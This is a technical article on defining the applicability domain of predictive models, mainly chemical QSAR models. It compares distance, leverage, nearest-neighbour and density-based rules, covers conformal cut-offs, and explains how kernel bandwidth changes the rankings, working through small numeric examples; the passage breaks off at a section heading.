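# Density estimates and one-class classifiers for deciding where a predictive model can be trusted

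## The problem and the simple rules for solving it

The applicability domain of a predictive model is the set of inputs for which its users accept its predictions as reliable. A model fitted to data usually predicts well only for inputs that resemble those data, and its output does not indicate when an input differs from them. Most work on defining the domain comes from chemistry and materials science, where a model often replaces a measurement that is expensive or requires testing on animals.

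A fitted predictor is a formula with adjustable constants. For example, a model might predict bioconcentration, the extent to which a chemical builds up in a fish relative to the water around it. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) rebuilt two such models from a European project called CAESAR. (A QSAR, or quantitative structure-activity relationship, model predicts a chemical's behaviour from its structure.) The formula takes five numbers computed from a chemical's molecular structure, and fitting adjusts the constants until the outputs are close to the measured values for 378 training chemicals. For one of the two models, the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error size, was 0.591 on the training chemicals and 0.600 on 95 others that the builders had set aside at random, both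 on a logarithmic scale.

The five numbers are the model's features, which chemists also call descriptors. They serve as coordinates, so each chemical is a point in a five-dimensional feature space, and the training set is a cloud of 378 points. A query is a new chemical that needs a prediction, and its point can be anywhere in that space.

The formula also returns a value for any query, because it doesn't check how far the query is from the cloud of training points. A rising straight line keeps rising past the last data point. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, returns an average of training values wherever the query falls, so its output looks ordinary even for an absurd input. The fish models are radial basis function networks, which are weighted sums of bumps centred at points in feature space. In the usual version, the bumps fade to zero far from every centre, leaving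 only a constant. Sahigara (2013), in *Tools for Prediction of Environmental Properties of Chemicals by QSAR/QSPR within REACH*, gives the example of a model fitted only to aromatic molecules (those with benzene-like rings) and then applied to molecules without such rings. The model still returns a number, but there is little reason to believe it. The fish model had a milder form of this problem. Its Q² (roughly, the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for) was 0.797 on 95 chemicals set aside at random, but 0.616 on 108 chemicals from another collection that were less similar to the training set.

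The EU chemicals law REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) lets a company submit a model's result in place of a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain and other conditions are met. The *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), guidance for regulators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also lists a defined domain among the requirements for a valid model but does not prescribe how to define it.

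That openness is hard to avoid. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that a model has no unique true domain against which to check a proposed one. Someone first has to decide what counts as a reliable prediction.

In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) give a reason to think a separate domain rule may be useful even alongside a good error bar, though some researchers have argued that it is redundant. Conformal prediction, for instance, uses a model's errors on a calibration set to build an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value. The guarantee assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the error bar becomes doubtful for a query from elsewhere. In most of their data sets, a rule using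 distances to nearby training molecules could flag where this happened.

### Features and scaling

Most domain rules consist of a score, which measures how far a query is from the training data, and a cut-off on that score. Both depend on the features and their units. Suppose one feature is molecular weight and another is the logarithm of the ratio in which a chemical divides between oil and water. A difference of 2 in the logarithm is a hundredfold change in that ratio, but it adds far less to an unscaled distance than an unremarkable difference of 50 in molecular weight does.

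The usual remedy is to standardise each feature, in both the training data and the query, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Schultz and colleagues do this before estimating densities. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transthyretin-Binding Activity* does it before measuring distances to the five nearest training compounds. Standardising gives every feature equal weight, including features irrelevant to the property being predicted, and it does not correct for features that duplicate one another.

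The choice of features matters at least as much as their scale. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a long list of yes-or-no entries recording which fragments it contains, and several kinds are common. *Provenance-Associated Confounding in Cross-Collection Comparisons of Urease Inhibitors* tests six of them on one library of 4,431 molecules, using the same similarity cut-off each time. The share of the library that fell outside the domain was 1.20% with one fingerprint and 97.04% with another. Part of that gap probably comes from using the same cut-off, since coarse fingerprints tend to give higher similarities than detailed ones. Even so, "outside the domain" means little unless the reader knows which features were used.

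### The rules

A small example is enough to compare the rules. It has one feature, five training inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and three queries at 2.5, 7 and 10.5.

The simplest rule is the bounding box. It accepts a query q if every feature lies within the range of the training data:

minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ qⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ for every feature j,

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of training input i. In the example the box runs from 1 to 10, so it accepts 2.5 and 7 and refuses 10.5. With two strongly correlated features the training points lie along a diagonal, and the box includes two corners with nothing in them. Rotating the axes to follow the data before drawing the box helps with the correlation. It does not help with a hole in the middle.

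The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all the training points. A query lies inside it if it is a weighted average of training inputs:

q = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1.

With a single feature, the hull and the box are the same. With more features, the hull fits the data more tightly but still includes empty space. Schultz and colleagues note that the hull of points on a circle includes the whole empty disc. Sahigara drew both regions for simulated data with four clusters and one isolated point between them, and both regions included all the space between the clusters. In a second simulation, with one cluster and two isolated points, those two points stretched both regions across a large empty area.

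A different approach starts from the middle of the data. With m for the training mean, the distance to the mean is

d(q) = √(Σⱼ (qⱼ − mⱼ)²).

The example has mean 4, so the distances are 1.5, 3 and 6.5, and 7 again scores much better than 10.5. Kaneko (2024), in *Evaluation and Optimization Methods for Applicability Domain Methods and Their Hyperparameters*, observes that this score works only when the data spread out concentrically from their mean. Otherwise the mean may fall in a gap in the data, and the gap will then get the safest scores.

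The cut-off is a matter of convention. Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rule in the literature and tried five, including the largest training distance, the 95th percentile of the training distances, and two or three times their average. In the example, the average training distance is 2.4, so a cut-off of twice the average (4.8) rejects 10.5, while three times the average (7.2) accepts everything. They chose the 95th percentile, mainly because it rejected a reasonable number of chemicals and mostly improved the statistics for the rest.

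The Mahalanobis distance allows for spread and correlation:

D(q) = √((q − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (q − m)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training features. Points at equal distance form an ellipse, elongated in the directions where the data vary most. If two features normally rise together, a query with one high and the other low counts as far away, even when neither value is unusual alone. With one feature the formula reduces to the distance from the mean in standard deviations (here 0.42, 0.85 and 1.84), so the order of the queries cannot change.

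Leverage comes from linear regression and is nearly the same quantity. If X is the table of training inputs, one per row, and each input begins with an extra 1 for the model's constant term, then

h(q) = qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹q.

In ordinary least squares, noise in the training values makes the prediction at q vary, with a variance equal to the leverage h(q) times the variance of the noise. This gives leverage a justification that the other simple scores lack, but only for linear models. For n training inputs, h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance. Leverage therefore depends on the square of the distance, although Sahigara calls it proportional to the distance itself.

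Rakhimbekova, Madzhidov and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions*, give the usual cut-off as 3(M + 1)/N for M features and N training inputs, which is three times the average training leverage. Sahigara uses two and a half times the average. The average in the example is 0.4 and the leverage of 10.5 is 1.045, so a cut-off of 1.2 accepts it and a cut-off of 1.0 refuses it. (Five points are really too few for the convention, since no training point can have a leverage above 1.)

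None of these rules takes account of where the individual training points are, beyond their extremes or their overall spread. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance does. In its common form it is the average distance from the query to its k closest training inputs:

dₖ(q) = (1/k) Σ ‖q − xᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest xᵢ.

With k = 1, the queries at 2.5, 7 and 10.5 score 0.5, 3 and 0.5, so 10.5 now ties with 2.5 and 7 is the worst of the three. The tie is awkward because 2.5 has training inputs on both sides, whereas the score at 10.5 depends entirely on one isolated input, which might be a recording error. Schultz and colleagues object to standard distances partly because a point near one outlier can score almost the same as a point near many training inputs. Raising k to 2 breaks the tie, with scores of 0.5, 3 and 3.5, and puts 7 narrowly ahead of 10.5 again.

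| Query | Box or hull | Distance to mean | Leverage | kNN, k = 1 | kNN, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | accept | 1.5 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | accept | 3 | 0.38 | 3 | 3 |
| 10.5 | refuse | 6.5 | 1.045 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A common kNN cut-off, which Rakhimbekova and colleagues describe for k = 1, is the mean distance from each training input to its nearest neighbour plus Z standard deviations of those distances, with Z usually 0.5. In the example, these distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The cut-off is therefore 3, which is exactly the distance from the query at 7 to its nearest training input. Without the training input at 10, the cut-off would be 1, so one isolated input loosens the rule throughout the feature space. A percentile cut-off is less sensitive to such an input once there are enough data.

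The five points alone don't determine whether 7 or 10.5 is the safer query, because they have no measured values attached. If the quantity to be predicted changes smoothly, the value at 10 is a good guide to the value at 10.5, but no point is as good a guide to the value at 7. If the relation is close to a straight line, 7 is a safe interpolation. Methods that estimate the density of the training data account for both how near the neighbours are and how many there are, but they too use only the inputs.

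### Scoring a rule

Comparing rules requires queries with known answers that were not used to fit the model. Suppose the model's errors at 2.5, 7 and 10.5 are 1, 3 and 1. The box accepts 2.5 and 7, while the k = 1 distance rule with a cut-off of 1 accepts 2.5 and 10.5.

Coverage is the share of queries that a rule accepts, here two thirds for both. High coverage makes a model more useful, but it is not evidence that the rule works. *FLiP-Z by Zimeck*, which presents a tool for judging whether a molecule resembles known fungicides, combines feature ranges, two distances to the mean and a density estimate. The distance cut-offs are set at the farthest training point, and a molecule is out of domain only if more than two of the four methods reject it. Fewer than 0.4% of the test molecules were out of domain. Perhaps the test molecules did resemble the training data, but such a lenient rule would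 reject very few molecules in any case. By contrast, a model in *BERT-AmPEP60*, which predicts the potency of antimicrobial peptides, did best under the strictest of four cut-offs on the distance to the mean, which covered only 44% of the data.

A rule can also reject queries that come from the same distribution as the training data, which is called false rejection. Setting the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training scores fixes the false rejection rate in advance at about one in twenty of these queries.

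Coverage should be reported with a measure of error. Sahigara and colleagues subtract the RMSE of the accepted queries from the RMSE of the refused ones, so a positive difference means that the refused queries had the larger error. In the example, the distance rule scores 3 − 1 = 2. The box scores 1 − 2.24 = −1.24, because it refused a good prediction and kept the bad one. If the errors at 7 and 10.5 were swapped, the two scores would be swapped too.

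*LogPpred*, on predicting how molecules divide between oil and water, is a current example of this measure in use. It favoured domain rules with higher errors outside the domain than inside, provided that coverage stayed adequate. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* reports a typical result for a rule that accepted 962 of 1,038 test compounds, a coverage of 92.68%. R² was 0.60 for the accepted compounds and about zero for the other 76, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the mean of the measured values. Rejected groups are often much smaller than 76 compounds, which makes the difference in error very noisy.

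Precision and recall require labeling each prediction as reliable or unreliable. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are reliable, and recall is the share of reliable predictions that the rule accepts. If an error above 2 counts as unreliable, the box has precision ½ and recall ½, and the distance rule scores 1 on both. In one of their tests, Schultz and colleagues call a prediction reliable if its error is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. Rakhimbekova and colleagues call a prediction unreliable only if its error exceeds three times the RMSE, which labels far fewer predictions unreliable. A rule that accepts everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the overall share of reliable predictions. That share ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 across the data sets and models in the test by Schultz and colleagues, so a precision of 0.7 could be much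 better than accepting everything or slightly worse.

Both numbers change with the cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this by plotting, for every possible cut-off, the share of reliable predictions accepted against the share of unreliable ones accepted. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unreliable prediction has a worse domain score than a randomly chosen reliable one, with ties counting half. A useless score has an area of 0.5. In the example, the k = 1 distance has an area of 1. The distance to the mean has an area of 0.5 because it correctly ranks the unreliable prediction at 7 as worse than the reliable one at 2.5, but wrongly ranks it as better than the reliable one at 10.5. Not all published areas are calculated this way. Schultz and colleagues report the area under a curve of precision against recall, and Rakhimbekova and colleagues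 use the rule's decision as the label and the size of the error as the score.

Kaneko avoids labels altogether. Sort the M test queries from most to least trusted, and for each i compute the coverage i/M and the RMSE of the first i predictions:

RMSEᵢ = √((1/i) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²), summed over j = 1 to i,

where y is the measured value and ŷ the prediction. Plotted against coverage, the RMSE should start low and rise as less trusted queries come in. For a given model every domain score ends at the same point, the RMSE of all the queries, so only the path differs, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Sorting the three example queries by k = 1 distance gives RMSEs of 1, 1 and 1.91. Sorting them by distance to the mean gives 1, 2.24 and 1.91. The left end of the curve is the weak part, because it rests on very few predictions, and Kaneko starts the area only where there are enough of them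 to steady the RMSE. In one of the eight data sets, made up of spectra of tablets, some settings had a low RMSE at low coverage for no better reason than the small number of samples behind it.

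## The region where training data are dense

The bounding box, the convex hull and the distance to the mean can all accept a query that falls in a gap inside the training data. A density-based rule avoids this by accepting a query only where training inputs are concentrated.

Suppose the training inputs are independent draws from some distribution with probability density p. Density is probability per unit volume, so a small region of volume v around a point x contains a new draw with probability of about p(x) × v. The density level set at level t is the set of all points where the density is at least t:

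L(t) = {x : p(x) ≥ t}.

Suppose a model has two features and its training inputs are spread evenly over a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1.1. The ring has an area of 1.26, so the density is 1/1.26 = 0.80 on the ring and zero everywhere else. For any density threshold above zero and up to 0.80, the level set is the ring itself. The convex hull is the full disc, which has an area of 3.80 and is two thirds empty. A query at the centre is inside the hull and exactly at the mean of the training inputs, but outside the level set.

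In practice, a user has to estimate p. But several difficulties with the region arise even when p is known exactly, and they are easier to see in that case.

### The smallest region with a given share

A density level is awkward to choose directly because density depends on units. If a feature changes from grams to kilograms, its values become a thousand times smaller and every density becomes a thousand times larger. It is easier to fix the share of the distribution that the region must contain, say 95%. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, recommend this because rescaling all volumes by a constant changes the level set at a given level but not the smallest region that contains a given share.

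Two definitions of the dense region start from the share of the data it must contain, 1 − α. The highest-density region is the level set with the highest level that still contains at least that share. The minimum-volume set is the smallest region, of any shape, that contains at least that share. *Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* (2020), which treats data on circles and spheres, links the two by stating that a region is as small as possible for the share it contains when the density at every point inside is at least as high as at every point outside.

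To prove this, let L be the level set at level t, with share exactly 1 − α, and let A be any other region with at least that share. Let m be the probability of the part of L outside A. The part of A outside L then has probability at least m. The density in the part of L outside A is at least t, so its volume is at most m/t. The density in the part of A outside L is below t, so if m is above zero, its volume is more than m/t and A is larger than L.

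The argument holds only if some level set has exactly the right share, and flat stretches of the density can prevent that. On the ring, every level set contains either all of the distribution or none of it. Removing any twentieth of the ring leaves a minimum-volume set with a 95% share, so there are infinitely many such sets and none is a level set. Scott and Nowak state the general result that, apart from sets of zero volume, a minimum-volume set includes all points with density above t and none with density below t, so minimum-volume sets can differ only in which points with density exactly t they include. If those points have zero volume, the three definitions agree.

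The smallest region containing a given share of the probability can be in separate pieces. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 4, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 spread evenly within the four unit intervals. The smallest region containing 80% of the probability is the first interval plus the third, with a total length of 2. The shortest single interval containing 80% runs from 0 to 2.67, because it must include the sparse second interval. Scott and Nowak apply this approach to histograms of simulated data, adding cells from the fullest down until they reach the required share, with an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 samples from a mixture of two normal distributions in two features, a related method using trees of square cells came very close to the true region.

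### The density cut-off as a test

Suppose a query comes either from the training distribution or from a uniform background, where every point in some bounded part of feature space is equally likely. The chance of accepting a background query is then the volume of the accepted region divided by the volume of that part. The minimum-volume set therefore accepts the fewest background queries among all regions that reject at most a share α of queries from the training distribution. In the example with four intervals, the level set accepts half of the background queries and the single interval accepts two thirds, while both reject 20% of queries from the training distribution.

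This is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among tests that decide between two known distributions with a fixed rate of false rejections, the one that catches the most cases of the second puts a cut-off on the ratio of their densities. When the background is uniform, its density is constant, so the ratio ranks queries exactly as p does.

Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), an early use of density for checking a predictor, examined how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of a neural network's output, with oil flow in pipelines as the application. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that Bishop's method amounts to a density ratio with a uniform density in the denominator. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, point out that many popular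 methods, including kernel density estimates and Gaussian mixtures, also assume a uniform reference distribution without stating it. On their account, the reference distribution and the density level together define what counts as an anomaly, and the user is responsible for choosing both.

The density cut-off can be a poor test if novel inputs are not uniformly distributed. The table adds a second background to the example that falls mostly in the interval where training data are densest.

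| Interval | Training share | Uniform background | Training ÷ uniform | Crowded background | Training ÷ crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2 |

With 20% false rejections allowed, the density rule rejects the second and fourth intervals. It detects 50% of novelties from the uniform background but only 10% of those from the crowded background. The best test for novelties from the crowded background instead rejects two fifths of the first interval and detects 32% of them.

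That second test would be a strange domain rule, however, because it refuses queries in the region that the training data cover best just because many novel inputs also fall there. If a chemist's new compounds are mostly variations on molecules that are common in the training set, the model may predict them well even though their origin is new. The ratio is the right quantity for deciding where a query came from, which is a separate question from whether its prediction is accurate.

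When a user does have a background in mind, Steinwart and colleagues show how to use it. Write h for the ratio of the training density to the background density, and ρ for the level. Label the training inputs +1 and a sample from the background −1, and give the two groups total weights of 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ). At a point x, the probability of the label +1 is then

h(x) / (h(x) + ρ),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the two groups therefore learns the level set. The same construction makes it possible to score competing rules without any examples of true anomalies. One estimates the false rejection rate from fresh data and the volume from fresh background samples, and of two rules with the same false rejection rate the one with the smaller volume is better.

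### Setting the cut-off from held-out points

Users typically compute the estimated density at every training point and set the cut-off at the 5th percentile. This corresponds to the 95th percentile of a distance, because unusual points have low density but large distance. However, the density estimate was fitted to those same points and tends to be too high at them. In a kernel density estimate, for instance, each training point's own kernel raises the estimate at that point. The cut-off is therefore too high, and the rule rejects more than 5% of new queries from the same distribution.

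Held-out points remove this bias. Fit the density estimate on one part of the data and compute its score s at n other points, which play no part in the fitting. For a query q, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define

u(q) = (1 + number of held-out points with s(xᵢ) ≤ s(q)) / (n + 1),

and refuse the query if u(q) is at most α. With 99 held-out points and a limit of 5%, the condition is (1 + count)/100 ≤ 0.05. The rule refuses a query when at most 4 of the 99 held-out points score as strange or stranger.

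The justification is that if the query comes from the same distribution as the held-out points, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The query therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest, or less if there are ties. This holds for any score, even one based on a bad density estimate. The rule needs at least 19 held-out points, because with fewer the smallest possible value of u is above 0.05 and the rule never refuses a query.

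The 5% false rejection rate is an average over possible sets of held-out points, but a user has only one set. For 99 points and a continuous score, the rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 5% for about 44% of them. With 999 points, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore construct a stricter version whose guarantee holds, with a chosen probability, for the held-out set in use and for all values of α at once. It catches fewer outliers. Even if the guarantee has to hold only at α = 5%, a user with 99 points who wants 90% confidence can refuse a prediction only when at most 1 held-out point, instead of at most 4, scores at least as strange as the new point.

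In a large library, a few real novelties may be hard to find among the false alarms. Of 10,000 queries from the training distribution, the ordinary rule refuses about 500 on average. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for many tests, still limits the expected share of false alarms among the refused queries. Other standard methods fail because the p-values are all computed from the same held-out points, which makes them slightly correlated. Fisher's method, for example, combines many p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers. With a large held-out set and a batch three times its size, its nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

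All these guarantees cover how often the rule rejects familiar queries, not how often it accepts novel ones. A score drawn at random would also reject 5% of familiar queries, but it would accept 95% of novel ones.

Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, separates the two problems mathematically. Ohn studies regions for an output given an input, but the formula applies equally to a region C in feature space. If L is the level set with share 1 − α and level t, then

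volume(C) − volume(L) = (share(C) − (1 − α))/t + shape error,

where the shape error is never negative and comes from points on the wrong side of the level. Held-out points correct the first term on average. The second depends on the density estimate. In the four-interval example, the interval from 0 to 2.67 has the correct share, so its extra length of 0.67 is entirely shape error.

Small errors in the density estimate add fairly little to the shape error. An estimate that is off by at most r everywhere can misplace only points whose true density is within a margin of t proportional to r. Under Ohn's conditions (roughly, a smooth density that is neither flat nor too steep near t), the volume of the region containing these points is also about proportional to r, so the wasted volume is of order r². Halving the largest error therefore cuts the waste to about a quarter. A small average error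 does not guarantee this, because the errors may be concentrated along the boundary.

A density rule's false rejections are concentrated in the sparsest part of the training distribution. If 3% of the training chemicals belong to an unusual family scattered over a wide area, a rule that rejects exactly 5% of chemicals from the training distribution might reject every new member of that family. Whether that is a fault depends on how well the model predicts the family.

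### The choice of coordinates

The more basic objection is that density depends on how the features are expressed. Suppose a feature x is positive and its natural logarithm has a standard normal distribution. On the log scale, the density is 0.40 at x = 1 and 0.24 at x = 0.37, so the first point looks safer. On the original scale, the densities are 0.40 and 0.66, which makes the second point look safer.

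The probabilities are the same on both scales, but the lengths are not. An interval of length 0.01 near x = 0.37 has a length of about 0.027 on the log scale, while one near x = 1 keeps a length of about 0.01. Taking logarithms therefore spreads the probability near 0.37 more thinly. In general, for a new feature z = f(x),

density of z at f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

and with several features a determinant, which measures how much f expands volume near x, takes the place of the derivative.

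The two scales also give different domains. The smallest region containing 95% of the training distribution runs from 0.14 to 7.10 when length is measured on the log scale, and from 0.026 to 5.19 on the original scale. A query at 0.05 is inside only the second region, and a query at 6 is inside only the first. Both rules falsely reject exactly 5% of points from the training distribution, so testing them on held-out points from it cannot show which is better.

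Linear changes to the features, such as standardising them or converting grams to kilograms, multiply every density by the same constant and so preserve the ranking of points by density. An estimate of the density may still change if the method uses spherical kernels in feature space. Nonlinear changes such as logarithms, square roots and reciprocals, which are routine in chemistry, can alter the ranking itself.

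Le Lan and Dinh take the objection further. Replacing x with the share of the distribution that lies below x gives a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no query looks more unusual than another. A similar change of several features makes almost any joint distribution uniform. They also prove that, for almost any ranking of the points, some continuous and reversible change of features produces a density with that ranking. With two or more features, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results concern the true density, so even a perfect density model would not help.

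One example is an image of 15,625 pixels in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and a few are white. The white and black pixels have the same density, about 0.001, even though the white ones look like anomalies, because the black shades are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times larger. The lowest density, 0.0001, belongs to a dark grey that is hard to tell from black. A rare kind of input can therefore have a high density if its members are nearly identical, which could happen with a small series of closely related molecules in a chemical training set.

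These constructions rest on Le Lan and Dinh's proposed principle that, with unlimited data, the decision about an input should not change under any continuous, reversible change of features. Someone defining an applicability domain need not accept this principle in full, because a fitted model's features are the quantities from which it computes its predictions rather than arbitrary labels for a molecule, and nobody would deliberately choose a needlessly complicated version of them. Still, the logarithm example involves only a simple change of scale, and a chemist could reasonably use either scale.

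Le Lan and Dinh find it more promising to state the background openly. Changing the features divides the training density and the background density at each point by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the background is uniform in x between 0 and 10, its density is 0.1, and the ratios at x = 1 and x = 0.37 are 4.0 and 6.6. On the log scale the background is no longer uniform. Its densities at these points are 0.1 and 0.037, but the ratios are still 0.40/0.1 = 4.0 and 0.243/0.037 = 6.6. Choosing the coordinates for a density cut-off therefore amounts to choosing a background.

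Ignorance is a weak justification for any particular background distribution. Steinwart and colleagues allow that a uniform background may seem reasonable when nothing else is known, but a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in ln x, so which background counts as uniform depends on the scale used.

It is better to choose the background using knowledge of the queries. A company that plans to screen a particular library could use a sample of it as the background, and the classification method of Steinwart and colleagues needs only such a sample, not a formula for the background. The danger, as in the table above, is that the ratio depends on where a query comes from even if the model handles it well.

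For an applicability domain, the most relevant justification for a choice of scale probably comes from the property being predicted. If equal steps in ln x change the property by roughly equal amounts, a training point at a given log distance is about equally informative wherever it lies, so it makes sense to measure volume on the log scale. Density then indicates how many training points lie close enough to be useful. This argument requires knowing roughly how the property responds to each feature, but not where novel queries come from. It gives a reason to expect a link between density and accuracy, but is not evidence of one.

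Yes-or-no features have probabilities instead of densities, and relabelling their values cannot change those probabilities. The choice of categories is still arbitrary, however, and merging two fragments into one entry or splitting one entry into two changes how rare a molecule appears.

### Estimating the density or only the boundary

A domain rule with a fixed cut-off needs only the boundary of the accepted region. This boundary can be found by estimating the whole density and cutting it at a chosen level, or it can be learned directly. Estimating the density gives a graded score, which can rank queries and lets the user change the cut-off later. Learning the boundary directly loses most of that information but may be an easier problem.

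*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, an early paper on the one-class support vector machine, argues that the density would answer any question that the data can answer, but that finding a region where most of the data lie is easier. Scott and Nowak add that guarantees for methods that estimate the whole density usually assume that it is smooth everywhere, whereas guarantees for methods that find the region directly need assumptions only at or near the chosen density level. Errors far from the boundary don't affect the region. For example, if the true density is ten times the level and the estimate is five times the level, the query is accepted either way.

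Whether the direct route works better in practice depends on the data. Steinwart and colleagues compared their background classifier, which learns only the boundary, with a single normal distribution, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of several normal distributions) and a one-class support vector machine. In two artificial problems with ten features and 1,000 training points, the data were close to one normal distribution or to a mixture of two. The density methods that assumed the right form did best, and the classifier came next at most levels. Steinwart and colleagues also tried a kernel density estimate, which assumes no particular form, but left it out of the results because it was substantially worse than the other methods in every case.

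Steinwart and colleagues' third problem used 11,664 hourly records of one computer's outgoing network traffic, with twelve features. The classifier and the Gaussian mixture were nearly tied, and both were much better than the single normal distribution and the one-class support vector machine at almost every level. The scoring used volume under a uniform background, which may be unfair to the one-class machine because that method doesn't use a background. Steinwart and colleagues would have preferred a background that reflected real anomalies in network traffic, but only their own method could have used it, so they kept the uniform one for the comparison.

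## Kernel density estimates and the choice of bandwidth

A kernel density estimate (KDE) puts a small bump, called the kernel, on every training point and averages the bumps. It assumes no overall shape for the distribution, so the accepted region can curve, contain holes or consist of separate pieces. For one feature and n training inputs, the estimate at a query q is

f(q) = (1/(nh)) Σᵢ K((q − xᵢ)/h),

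where K is the shape of the bump, with an area of 1, and the bandwidth h sets its width. With d features it is

f(q) = (1/(nhᵈ)) Σᵢ K((q − xᵢ)/h).

Stretching a bump by a factor h in each of d directions multiplies its volume by hᵈ, and dividing by hᵈ undoes this. Epstein, Dwaraknath and Winnicki (2026), in *Flash-SD-KDE*, trace the method to papers by Rosenblatt in 1956 and Parzen in 1962. Chemists often call it a potential function because each training point, like an electric charge, adds to a field that fades with distance.

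The most common kernel is the Gaussian,

K(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2).

The Epanechnikov kernel is an upside-down parabola. For one feature it is K(u) = ¾(1 − u²) when |u| is at most 1, and zero otherwise. With more features, ‖u‖² replaces u² and the constant changes so that the kernel still integrates to 1.

The choice of kernel has little effect on the overall error of the estimate, as Chen (2017) notes in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*. For a domain rule, it matters mainly far from the data. A Gaussian bump never reaches zero, so the estimate can rank any two queries, however remote. (Software should compare log densities, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the density to zero about 39 bandwidths from the nearest training point.) An Epanechnikov bump is exactly zero beyond one bandwidth, h, so every query farther than h from all training points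 gets the same score of zero. A rule that accepts every query with a nonzero density is therefore a nearest-neighbour rule with cut-off h. Schultz and colleagues use this kernel, and in some of their tests the best density cut-off was zero.

The same bandwidth h smooths less with an Epanechnikov kernel than with a Gaussian one. An Epanechnikov bump has a standard deviation of h/√5, so it needs a bandwidth of 2.24 to have about the same spread as a Gaussian bump with a bandwidth of 1.

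### How the bandwidth changes the ranking

The earlier example had training inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated densities at the three queries are:

| Bandwidth | Query 2.5 | Query 7 | Query 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.0018 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.031 |

At bandwidth 1, the query at 7 is three bandwidths from its nearest training points, 4 and 10. Each contributes 0.0044 to the sum, and dividing the total by 5 gives a density of 0.0018. The query at 10.5 is half a bandwidth from the point at 10, which contributes 0.352 and gives a density of 0.070. At bandwidth 3, all five kernels contribute appreciably at 7. Their contributions are 0.054, 0.099, 0.164, 0.242 and 0.242, and dividing the sum by nh = 15 gives 0.053. The density at 10.5 still comes mostly from the kernel at 10, which is now lower and wider. The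 query at 7 has the higher density of the two once the bandwidth exceeds about 2.1.

This reversal is an instance of a general result. Let d₁ be the distance from a query to its nearest training point and dᵢ the distances to the others. Apart from a constant that is the same for all queries, the Gaussian estimate is

exp(−d₁²/2h²) × [1 + Σ exp(−(dᵢ² − d₁²)/2h²)], summed over the other points.

The bracket lies between 1 and n. If query a has nearest distance a₁ and query b has a larger nearest distance b₁, the ratio of a's density to b's is therefore at least exp((b₁² − a₁²)/2h²)/n. This bound grows without limit as h shrinks, so a small enough bandwidth ranks queries by nearest-neighbour distance. When two queries have the same nearest distance, the one with more training points at that distance ranks higher. The queries at 2.5 and 10.5 are both 0.5 from their nearest training points, but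 2.5 has two points at that distance, so the ratio of its density to that of 10.5 tends to 2.

For a very wide bump, exp(−x) is close to 1 − x, and the sum of the five exponentials depends only on the average squared distance from the query to the training points. That average equals

‖q − m‖² + s²,

where m is the training mean and s² is the average squared distance of the training points from m. Since s² (10 in the example) is the same for every query, the ranking becomes that of distance to the mean. With an Epanechnikov kernel this is exact as soon as the bandwidth exceeds the distance from each query to its farthest training point.

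A KDE can therefore have the weaknesses of either rule. A small bandwidth can make the area around a single isolated training point look safe, while a large one can do the same for the gap in the middle of the data. For training inputs on the ring with radii 0.9 and 1.1, the estimated density is highest at the empty centre once the bandwidth exceeds about 0.7.

### Bias and variance

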